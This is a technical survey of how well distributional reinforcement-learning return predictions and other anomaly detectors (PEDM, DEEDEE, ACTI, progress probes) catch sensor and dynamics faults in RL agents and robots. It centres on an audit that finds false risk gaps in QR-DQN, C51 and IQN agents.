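C51 and its successors play Atari games better than agents that learn only means, but this advantage may not come from accurate distributions. In *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) studied the source of the advantage by giving both kinds of learner the same experience. They proved that, with a table or a linear predictor, many distributional methods produce the same means as ordinary methods after every update. An agent that chooses actions by their means therefore behaves the same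 way whichever method it uses. In a 12-by-12 grid, one distributional method performed exactly like ordinary learning when both used the same random seed.

With deep networks, C51 generally did better than an ordinary deep Q-network on CartPole and on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent has to swing up. Lyle and colleagues attribute this mainly to better learning in the network's earlier layers and to C51's softmax output. Quantile learning can also estimate the mean more accurately than ordinary TD in random environments. An agent can get either benefit even if the tails of its predicted distribution are badly wrong, so a high score is not evidence that an alarm based on those tails would work.

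### Prasad's audit

Prasad (2026), in *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, applied the restart check to 33 trained agents. The agents played Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10-by-10 grid. The games are random, partly because they sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. For each game, Prasad trained five QR-DQN agents, three C51 agents and three IQN agents.

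The audit looks at the two actions with the highest predicted means and asks whether they differ in risk. Its measure is the excess Wasserstein gap:

excess gap = W(Z₁, Z₂) − |μ₁ − μ₂|,

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two return distributions, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their means. Subtracting the difference in means leaves only the part of the distance that comes from a difference in shape.

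| Return from action 1 | Return from action 2 | Wasserstein distance | Difference in means | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 5 | always 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| always 5 | 0 or 10, equally likely | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| always 6 | 0 or 10, equally likely | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 or 10, equally likely | 0 or 10, equally likely | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is zero if one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. If it is positive, each action is better at some quantiles, so a cautious agent and a bold one could reasonably choose differently. Prasad calls a positive predicted gap a risk claim.

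For each agent, Prasad collected 2,000 states during play and ranked them by predicted gap. Prasad audited 49 of them from all parts of the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%. From each audited state, Prasad ran the game 2,000 times for each of the two actions, following the agent's usual policy after the first move. A predicted gap counted as refuted if it was larger than the real gap could plausibly be, at 95% confidence. It counted as confirmed if the measured gap was larger than chance would produce between two sets of runs with the same action. Many predicted gaps were neither confirmed nor refuted.

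| Algorithm | Game | Refuted, top 2% | Refuted, rest | Correlation of predicted and measured gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Breakout | 84% | 20% | 0.02 |
| QR-DQN | Seaquest | 84% | 15% | −0.01 |
| QR-DQN | Asterix | 66% | 5% | −0.04 |
| C51 | Breakout | 81% | 10% | 0.02 |
| C51 | Seaquest | 95% | 16% | 0.05 |
| C51 | Asterix | 57% | 5% | −0.11 |
| IQN | Breakout | 64% | 7% | 0.08 |
| IQN | Seaquest | 79% | 7% | −0.11 |
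| IQN | Asterix | 40% | 8% | −0.08 |

After correction for the number of tests, the audit confirmed none of the gaps in the 1,617 states. Hidden information doesn't seem to explain this result, because even in states where the screen nearly determined the possible outcomes, the audit refuted 80% of QR-DQN's strongest predictions in Breakout and 91% in Asterix.

A small predicted gap is almost impossible to refute, and ranking gaps by size also selects the largest errors, so the high refutation rates in the top 2% don't show that the network is worse there than elsewhere. Prasad checked this by shuffling each QR-DQN agent's predicted gaps among its audited states. The audit refuted 81% of the largest shuffled gaps and 79% of the largest unshuffled ones, so the networks did no better than chance at assigning their largest gaps to the right states.

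The near-zero correlations also need some care because the real gaps in these games were too small for the audit to confirm any, which left very little real variation for the predictions to follow. The networks clearly predicted differences that weren't there, but the MinAtar games can't show whether they would have recognized large real ones.

### A game with known risks

Prasad built a simple game, RiskyGrid, to check that the audit could find real differences in risk. The agent walks along a ten-step corridor. At each step it can take a safe reward of 0.5 or a gamble that gives 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g with equal probability. The value of g differs from step to step, and the agent's input includes all the values. Both choices have the same mean reward, so they differ only in risk.

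On RiskyGrid, the audit confirmed 97% of the gaps for QR-DQN, and the correlation between predicted and measured gaps was 0.92. A second version used gambles as small as 0.05, close to the smallest gap the audit can detect. There, the audit confirmed 96–100% of the gaps for every g above zero, with a correlation of 0.89. A flaw in the audit is therefore unlikely to explain why it confirmed no gaps in MinAtar.

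RiskyGrid also shows that QR-DQN can learn real differences in risk, at least in a short game where the input includes the size of each gamble. The predicted gaps in spread between the gamble and the safe action were in the right order, but their sizes were wrong. For gambles of 0.4, the measured gap averaged 0.350 and the predicted gap only 0.165. Either the gamble's predicted distribution was too narrow or the safe action's was too wide. Correct ranking alone is not enough for a detector, because a distribution that is too narrow would cause false alarms and one that is too wide would hide faults.

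### Two ways to get a false result

Prasad made two mistakes in earlier versions of the audit, and both produced convincing results. An engineer who checks a detector by restarting a simulator could easily make the same mistakes.

One mistake was to copy the saved game along with its random number generator. Every restart then used the same random numbers and replayed the same future, so real outcomes appeared to have no spread. Prasad concluded from the first audit that every risk claim was false. A game with random events had become perfectly predictable, which was the clue to the mistake. Giving each copy a new random seed fixes the problem.

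The other mistake was to expect a distance of zero between two samples from the same distribution. Two sets of runs always differ by chance, and because a distance can't be negative, these differences don't average out to zero. Prasad drew pairs of samples from a single return distribution in one Breakout state, where returns had a standard deviation of about 2.3. With 200 runs in each sample, the excess gap averaged 0.07 and exceeded 0.22 in 5% of pairs. An earlier audit had used a fixed threshold of 0.05 and counted two thirds of the claims as confirmed, but those confirmations were all noise.

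The difference due to chance shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so it is about a third as large with 2,000 runs as with 200. With 20 runs, a more realistic number for a physical robot, it would be about three times as large as with 200. The final audit avoided the problem by measuring the chance difference separately for each state.

### What the audit means for an alarm

A detector requires the tail probability for the action the agent took, but the audit did not test that probability. The excess gap does not include errors that both predictions share. If a network predicts a return of 0 or 10 for both actions when the real return is always 5, the predicted gap is zero and the audit detects no error. A detector using that network would treat an impossible return of 10 as normal.

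Conversely, a false gap may barely affect an alarm. Suppose the real returns of two actions have the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.3, and the network predicts a standard deviation of 2.3 for one and 2.5 for the other. The excess gap is 0.16, close to the average of 0.18 among the strongest claims of three fully trained QR-DQN agents in Breakout. The audit would probably refute the claim, but the effect on an alarm would be modest. With the wider prediction, an alarm for the lowest 1% of returns would go off on 0.6% of healthy runs instead of the intended 1%.

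The same gap is much more serious when the outcome is certain. One in five of QR-DQN's strongest predictions in Breakout came from states where the agent had already lost the ball. All 2,000 runs from such a "doomed" state gave the same return, but the network predicted wide distributions, with an excess gap of up to 0.44. A gap of 0.44 requires a predicted standard deviation of at least 0.22 for one or both actions, when the correct value is zero.

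These doomed states are direct evidence of a problem for anomaly detection. When only one return is possible, any other return proves that something has changed. A detector with an accurate distribution would catch even a tiny deviation, but one using the learned distribution could treat a deviation of 0.2 as ordinary. It might still flag a large deviation, depending on how wide the predicted distribution is. The audit doesn't show how common such errors are, because Prasad found these states by looking for the largest predicted gaps.

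Prasad came closest to testing the tails by comparing the mean of the worst 10% of returns (conditional value at risk, or CVaR). This test used the states with the strongest claims where the two actions really did differ in risk. In Breakout, QR-DQN's distributions identified the safer action 81% of the time, while choosing the action with the higher mean did so 44% of the time. In Seaquest, the distributions were right 34% of the time, compared with 63% for the mean, and in Asterix they were close to chance. C51's distributions did worse than the mean in all three games. The learned tails can therefore contain useful information, but Prasad found no rule that predicts when to trust them. The samples were small, with 14 to 35 states per game and algorithm.

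### Where the errors come from

More training did not remove the false gaps. Prasad audited three Breakout agents at several stages of training and found refutation rates of 81% after 500,000 steps and 83% after three million, although their scores rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Across all 33 agents, those that played better did not make fewer false claims. The errors also differed between agents. When Prasad gave the same states to the four other QR-DQN agents trained on the same game, they typically reproduced only about 4% of a strong claim's size.

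If the gaps reflected real randomness in the game, all five agents should have learned similar ones. Prasad concludes that the gaps come from training, and suspects the cause is that all three algorithms bootstrap whole distributions while the policy is still changing. This fits the instability under a changing policy that Bellemare and colleagues described in the original C51 paper.

Prasad also audited two publicly available QR-DQN agents trained on full Atari games. For Breakout, the audit refuted all 14 of the strongest claims. For Seaquest, the predicted gaps were so small that the audit could refute only two claims. Both agents were trained without randomly repeated actions but audited with them, so this isn't a clean replication. Prasad also tried to train agents with repeated actions, but they did not play well enough to be worth auditing.

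### Attempted repairs

Prasad first tried training QR-DQN to choose actions by their CVaR, so that the agent's choices depended on the shape of its distributions. The audit still refuted 88–98% of the strongest claims and confirmed none.

Averaging the quantiles of five networks helped somewhat. The refutation rate fell from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but barely changed in Seaquest. The audit confirmed eight gaps in Breakout and none in the other two games.

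Prasad also tried to correct the predicted gaps after training, with a rule that could change their sizes but not their order. This worked very well on RiskyGrid. In MinAtar, the only correction that reduced the refutation rate shrank the strongest claims to 12–22% of their size, and the corrected predictions no longer identified any real differences in risk. So a network can pass a calibration check by making predictions that are almost useless. The predictor that gave the corridor and the lobby the same distribution had a similar fault.

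Other proposals haven't been tested this way. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues, 2024) combines quantile networks with a calibrated estimate of uncertainty, and Zanger and colleagues use an ensemble whose members represent distributions in different ways. Prasad lists both among the repairs that researchers could now evaluate with the audit. The repairs also didn't include freezing the policy and continuing to train only the distribution, which would be an obvious next test for a monitor because it removes one of the suspected causes.

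### Training on real returns

As a final control, Prasad continued training QR-DQN networks on the returns from the restarts, without bootstrapping, to test whether they could represent the real distributions. The networks could fit those distributions, but this simple retraining did not remove the false differences in risk.

The result is more encouraging for anomaly detection than it may seem, because an alarm needs an accurate distribution for just one action, and the control suggests that the network can learn one. Comparing two actions is a stricter test, since two nearly correct distributions can differ slightly in shape even when the real ones are identical. The control therefore gives some support to fitting observed returns directly, as Physical Intelligence did for π∗0.6.

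This evidence gives only limited support to the claim that learned return distributions match real ones, because the training returns came from thousands of restarts at selected states. A deployed robot normally provides one return for each state it visits, so the network would have to combine information from similar states. It could still get the tails of the distribution wrong where data from similar states are scarce.

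Prasad released the trained agents and the raw returns, so other researchers could test the tail probabilities without rerunning the games. For each audited state and action, they could count how many of the 2,000 real returns have a predicted tail probability below 1%. The counts would show how much the false-alarm rate varies from state to state.

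## What returns cannot show, and detectors that watch states and transitions

Even a detector with the exact return distribution for every state, free of the errors that Prasad found, would not catch every fault. Its score would measure only how probable the recorded return is for a healthy agent that follows the original policy from the recorded state. A fault can leave the return unchanged, and it can also distort the recorded return or state.

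### Faults that the total hides

A fault can change the return in two ways that cancel out. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for each step and 5 points for each collision, with no discounting, and normally makes a detour around the people in the lobby. If its obstacle sensor fails, it may drive straight through the crowd, saving five steps but hitting one person, and its return will be the same as on a normal run. Separate GVFs for travel time and collisions would both show a change, so it makes sense to monitor the parts of a reward as well as their sum.

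Some faults don't affect the return until something else goes wrong. For example, a drone with a broken emergency parachute uses as much battery as one with a working parachute.

An agent may also cope with a fault so well that its return barely falls. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on sensor noise that lowered an agent's total reward by only 1%. In CartPole, its own detector, which uses the agent's observations, reached an AUROC of 0.90 on one version of this noise. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A drop this small would be much harder to detect from returns. If healthy returns had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, a 1% drop would be a fifth of a standard deviation, and a detector would need to average about 400 runs before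 the drop equaled four standard errors.

### Returns that are too good

Alarms are often set to go off only for low returns, but a surprisingly high return can also indicate a fault. The delivery robot in the first section earns 10 points for reaching the door, and its return from three steps away is 6.2. If a faulty door sensor registers an arrival after the first step, the return is 10, although the robot hasn't delivered anything. An alarm for low returns would not go off, however accurate the predicted distribution.

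Testing for unusually high returns as well as low ones makes an alarm slightly less sensitive to low returns. With normally distributed returns and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the cutoff for low returns moves from 2.33 to 2.58 standard deviations below the mean. A fault that lowers the return by three standard deviations would then set off the alarm 66% of the time instead of 75%. This loss of sensitivity seems acceptable when the rewards come from sensors that can fail.

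A faulty reward signal can also hide other faults. Suppose the drone's gauge estimates battery use from the motor commands instead of measuring it, counting 2% for each clockwise move and 1% for each counterclockwise one. The leaky engine would have no effect on the recorded total. Detecting the leak would require an independent measurement, such as the battery's voltage.

Conversely, detectors that ignore the reward cannot detect a change in the reward alone. In their November 2026 paper on transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues made the recorded rewards drift and changed nothing else. None of the paper's fifteen detectors uses the rewards, so their scores did not change. The AUROC of a CUSUM detector that does use them rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the drift grew stronger.

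### When the reference no longer fits

A corrupted observation can also make the prediction wrong, because the detector chooses its return distribution based on the state the agent seems to be in. If glare on the camera makes the corridor look like the lobby, the detector will use the lobby's distribution. A return of −14 from the corridor, which should be a strong warning, will then look ordinary, even though both distributions are correct. A detector that examines the camera image has a better chance of noticing the glare.

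A new policy also makes the old distributions wrong, even if nothing is broken. Suppose engineers update the randomly wandering drone to move counterclockwise nine times in ten. If we ignore failed moves, its mean battery use from L1 falls from 4.5% to about 1.4%. With the leaky engine, the updated drone uses about 2.6% on average, still well below the old healthy mean. An alarm that triggers when the average exceeds 4.5% would miss the leak. A two-sided alarm would eventually flag the updated drone whether or not its engine leaked.

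A clockwise move from L1 uses 2% of the battery under either policy, so a detector that predicts the result of each action can keep its old predictions after this update, as long as its training data covers the states and actions that are common under the new policy. But it can't detect a policy fault like the broken navigation system.

As White pointed out for UDE, a predictor that keeps learning can adapt to a fault. Suppose the drone's predictor corrects its estimate for L1 by a tenth of the error after every trip. When the engine starts to leak, mean battery use rises from 4.5% to 7.5%. The estimate is then 3 points below the new mean, and this gap shrinks by about a tenth with each trip, to 0.3 points after 22 trips. The CUSUM alarm described earlier takes about 37 trips to detect this leak, and by then the gap would be 0.06 points.

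### Why an alarm does not name its cause

A drone that uses too much battery may have a leaky engine, a heavy parcel, a broken navigation system or a faulty gauge, or it may be flying into a headwind. Each problem needs a different response, but a single improbable return doesn't show which one occurred.

Several readings can narrow the list of possible causes. In the reverse-return example, the leaky engine raises average battery use at every location, while the broken navigation lowers it at L1 and raises it sharply at L3. Comparing several GVFs can help in the same way. When White put a weight in a robot's cargo bay, the surprise score rose for battery current but barely changed for bumping, which suggests a problem with the robot rather than the room. But these patterns only help distinguish causes that an engineer has already thought of.

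### Is a prediction good if it matches what happens?

Kearney, Koop and Pilarski argue in the journal version of *What's a Good Prediction?* that a more accurate prediction can be less useful to an agent. Their first example is a signal that switches between 0 and 1, predicted with a discount factor of 0.3. A useful prediction rises before the signal does, but a "tracking" estimator that only repeats the latest value has lower total error than an imperfect prediction of this kind.

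If we scale the return so that a constant signal of 1 has a return of 1, the tracking estimator is wrong only just before each switch, and its errors there add up to about 1.4 per switch. A prediction that anticipates every switch but is always off by 0.1 accumulates a larger error in 15 steps. If the switches are more than 15 steps apart, the tracking estimator therefore has the smaller total error, even though it never gives warning of a switch.

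The second example takes place in a square 30-by-30 pen in Minecraft. The agent observes 100 randomly chosen pixels of its camera image and whether it is touching something. It learns a GVF that predicts whether it would touch a wall if it reached out. One version of the GVF uses the pixels. The other has a single constant input, so it can only follow the recent touch signal. Over 250,000 steps, the version with the constant input had the lower error, but it predicted a wall only when the agent was already touching one.

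The agent then used each touch prediction as the signal for two more GVFs, which predicted whether it could touch a wall after turning left or right. Those built on the constant-input version were badly wrong. One predicted a wall on the agent's left even as the agent turned away from it. Yet their error scores were only slightly worse than the other pair's. Kearney and colleagues propose examining the learner's internal parameters instead of error. They divided the size of the learned weights by the learned step sizes, and this ratio separated the useful predictions from the useless ones.

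The Minecraft result depends heavily on the choice of RUPEE as the error score. RUPEE estimates how far a predictor is from the best it can do with its own inputs. A predictor with one constant input can't do much, so it easily gets close to its best. The researchers say that a low RUPEE does not imply accuracy. The difference was obvious when they compared the predictions with the true answers, which is possible in a small pen but rarely on a real robot.

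Judging predictions against observations also makes more sense in anomaly detection than in most uses, because a detector works by comparing the two. Kearney and colleagues mention surprise, measured by UDE, as a way to detect faults, but their warning still applies to the choice of predictor. An estimator that repeats the drone's latest battery drain may have a small error on a healthy drone, but its error is small again soon after a steady leak begins. Engineers should therefore compare predictors by how many faults they catch at a fixed false-alarm rate, not by prediction error.

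### Predicting the next observation

A detector can predict everything the agent observes instead of only the return. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) trains a modified IQN for each observed quantity, such as the pole's angle in CartPole, to predict the distribution of that quantity's next value from earlier observations. Each network has a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. The actual value is observed one step later, so training doesn't need bootstrapping.

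The detector looks further ahead by sampling a possible next observation, feeding it back into the network and repeating. The anomaly score is the average distance between the actual observation and 40 predicted samples, eight from each of five networks. Like the interval score, it is high wherever healthy outcomes vary widely. For a correctly predicted normal distribution, the average healthy score is 1.13 times the standard deviation.

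Danesh and Fern tested seven simulated tasks with four kinds of sensor fault and four changes in the dynamics, such as wind or different gravity. With predictions one step ahead, the AUROC was about 0.98 or higher for sensor faults in six of the seven tasks, but only 0.78 to 0.87 for changed dynamics. The alarm went off on 7–17% of healthy steps, which they consider too often for practical use. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead made a slowly drifting sensor easier to detect and a dead sensor harder. An engineer makes a similar choice when setting γ for a return-based detector.

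Returns might have helped detect the faults that were hardest to detect with this method. In CartPole, the average return fell from 500 to about 435 with the sensor faults and to about 409 with changed dynamics. But Danesh and Fern did not test a return-based detector or report how much the returns varied, so it is unclear how many runs such a detector would have needed.

Haider and others introduced the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) in 2023, and it has become a common baseline. As Mittag and colleagues describe it, each network in the ensemble takes the current state and action and outputs a normal distribution for the next state. The detector draws several samples from each network, and its score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the nearest sample, so predicting other outcomes as well doesn't raise the score. PEDM may remain usable after a policy update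 because its networks receive the action as an input, whereas Danesh and Fern's networks learn what one policy tends to do next.

### Measuring how unusual a state is

Some detectors make no prediction about the future and only compare the current state with healthy ones. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take the numbers in the second-to-last layer of the policy network, called features, as a summary of what the agent sees. They group healthy states by the action the agent chose and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features f in each group. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group,

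M = min over groups of (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

With a single feature, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also accounts for their correlations. If the features in each group are normally distributed, a chi-squared distribution gives the threshold, which is 23.2 for ten features and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Real features may not be normal, so an engineer should still check the false-alarm rate on held-out healthy runs.

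The researchers designed the method to detect random noise, deliberately misleading changes to the image, and images from other games. They also adapted it for an agent that is still learning. The policy network's features change during learning, so the method keeps recomputing their means and covariances from recent data. A slow fault could therefore come to look normal, as it could with a predictor that keeps learning. The method also scores each state separately, so it can't detect normal states that occur in the wrong order.

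DEEDEE, the detector by Aljaafari and colleagues, looks at a window of ten steps and computes two statistics for each observed quantity. The first is the mean. The second measures how similar the latest value is to the others in the window:

k = s · exp(−d/σ²),

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and the others, and s and σ are constants. The detector passes both statistics to an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that give a high score to points they can separate from the rest in a few splits. It then averages the scores over all observed quantities. An older detector, DEXTER, works similarly but computes 794 statistics for each window. DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 for DEXTER.

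The first statistic is closely related to a return, because the mean over ten steps is the total divided by ten. Used alone, it reached an AUROC of 0.80 on the CartPole noise that reduced the agent's reward by only 1%. This suggests that totals can reveal faults that reward does not, if the monitor adds up the right signals. The table compares the detectors' AUROC on some of the tests.

| Test | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
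|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, light sensor noise | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Reacher, strong sensor noise | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Reacher, strong noise in the dynamics | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Reacher, severe noise in the actions | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Reacher, severe change in body mass | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

In the first three tests, the noise at each step depends on the noise one step earlier. DEEDEE beat PEDM in 23 of the 24 tests with such correlated noise, but PEDM was far better at detecting four of the five severe physical faults in Reacher. Aljaafari and colleagues tuned σ on 100 extra episodes. If those episodes included examples of the faults, DEEDEE had an advantage that it would not have against an unknown fault.

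### Eight detectors and nine faults

In July 2026, Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on the same faults in OOD-RL-Bench. In LunarLander, the agent lands a simulated spacecraft using eight measurements, including the spacecraft's position, speed and tilt. The researchers fitted the detectors to 30 healthy runs, then tested them on 20 runs for each fault. Each test run lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault started at step 166.

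None of the eight detectors used a return distribution. The three most successful were PEDM, summary statistics over a moving window, and kernel density estimation, which measures how many healthy states lie near the current one. The other five used Mahalanobis distance, CUSUM, disagreement between dynamics models, the error of a network trained to reproduce healthy states, and how fast neighboring trajectories diverge.

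The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The false-alarm column gives the share of healthy steps above a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps. The delay is the average number of steps before the detector's own alarm went off, counting runs without an alarm as 334 steps.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
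| Sensor dropout | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Stuck actuator | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| All movements scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
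| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

Corrupted readings were easy to detect unless the corruption was only a delay. A delayed reading is a normal state that no longer fits the current action, so a detector that checks single states can't detect it.

A high AUROC did not guarantee a timely alarm. PEDM had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but its threshold was the highest score in a set of held-out healthy transitions, and most faulty scores stayed below it for hundreds of steps. When all movements grew larger, the window statistics had an AUROC of 0.899, slightly lower than PEDM's for that fault, but raised the alarm after 27 steps.

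These faults were also large. PEDM's AUROC of 0.927 is for movements 2.2 times their normal size. It fell to 0.61 when movements were only 15% larger than normal.

The stuck-actuator result again shows why an alarm doesn't identify its cause. Kernel density uses only the lander's state, so it detects where the lander has drifted, not what the engine did. Mittag and colleagues warn against treating such an alarm as a diagnosis of the actuator.

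A return-based detector would probably have done poorly on the first five faults. The researchers applied them to the recorded observations after the run, so the lander's flight was healthy, and its return could have looked unusual only if the corrupted readings led to a wrong prediction. The last four faults changed the lander's real movements and so could have changed its return. They are four of the five hardest faults in the table, so it would be useful to add a return-based detector to the benchmark. The results come from one task and one trained policy, and the ranking could differ for others.

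### False detections in healthy runs

Many anomaly scores change during a run even when nothing is wrong, for example because states near the end are harder to predict. If researchers compare the steps after a fault with the steps before it, they may mistake this change for an effect of the fault. OOD-RL-Bench instead compares each faulty step with the same step of a healthy run that started from the same random seed. With this comparison, the AUROC of the detector based on diverging trajectories dropped from 0.90 to 0.54.

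In November, Mittag and colleagues labeled the later part of healthy runs as anomalous, and eight of fifteen detectors appeared to detect the nonexistent fault. Danesh and Fern compared earlier and later steps of the same runs, as did Aljaafari and colleagues, so this effect may have influenced both groups' figures.

Raw errors in predicted returns could drift in the same way, because fewer rewards remain near the end of a run. An advantage of using the whole return distribution is that its tail probabilities would not drift this way if the distribution were exact.

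### Comparing transitions with their reverse

The November paper mainly tested an idea from physics. Mittag and colleagues wanted to tell faults apart from moments that are merely hard to predict, so they trained one network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to predict the current state from the next one. The detector compares the probabilities that the two networks assign to a transition. If a healthy transition is hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should largely cancel in this comparison, whereas a fault might change one probability more than the other.

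Their detector, ACTI, takes the difference between the two log-probabilities and measures how many standard deviations it is from its healthy average at the same time step. It then averages the result over the last 20 steps. In tests on six tasks with ten trained policies each, ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen detectors, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. It was also about 127 times faster, at 1.7 microseconds per transition.

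However, the reverse network was unnecessary. A version with only the forward network, but the same calibration and averaging, did not differ significantly in AUROC and raised the alarm about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this version. Averaging over 20 steps instead of using single steps added 0.040 to the AUROC in tests with medium-sized faults, and calibrating each time step separately added 0.009. Giving the networks the action added 0.010 across all fault sizes. Without the forward-only version as a control, they would have credited the detector's success to the reverse network. Tests of learned return distributions need a similar control, such as a detector that uses only the mean but has the same calibration and averaging.

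The averages cover only four faults, because the others did not meet the researchers' criteria in all six tasks. Three of the four are corrupted observations, which most detectors catch easily. The threshold was also loose, with about 5% of healthy steps setting off the alarm. If false alarms were independent, a healthy agent would produce one every 20 steps on average, which makes ACTI's average delay of 11 steps less impressive. Averaging makes false alarms cluster, which lengthens the gaps between them, but an operator would still need a much stricter threshold.

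### Comparing a robot's progress with the clock

Researchers also build monitors for robot models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) monitor π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. They estimate what fraction of the task remains by applying a linear formula to the model's internal activations. They train the formula on successful runs, labeling each moment with the true fraction, which falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0 at the end.

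During a task, the monitor compares this estimate with the fraction that should remain according to the clock:

score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ),

where t is the current step and μ is the average length of a successful run. If a task normally takes 100 steps and the estimate at step 50 is 0.8, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the robot is well behind schedule. The training requires no failed runs, and the monitor needs very little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones.

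The estimated fraction is similar to π∗0.6's value function, which is also trained to predict how much of a task is left. The progress monitor can react before the task ends because it compares the current estimate with a schedule and doesn't need the final total.

The monitor also shares some weaknesses with return-based alarms. It is designed to ignore runs that are ahead of schedule, so if a robot skipped a step and its activations still registered progress, the score would stay low. The schedule also depends only on the average length of successful runs. Suppose the average is 100 steps but some successful runs take 150. At step 75 of such a run, half of the task remains when only a quarter should, so even a perfect estimate gives a score of 0.25. The score doesn't show whether one successful run in five is this late or one in a thousand, but a learned distribution of the time remaining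 could.
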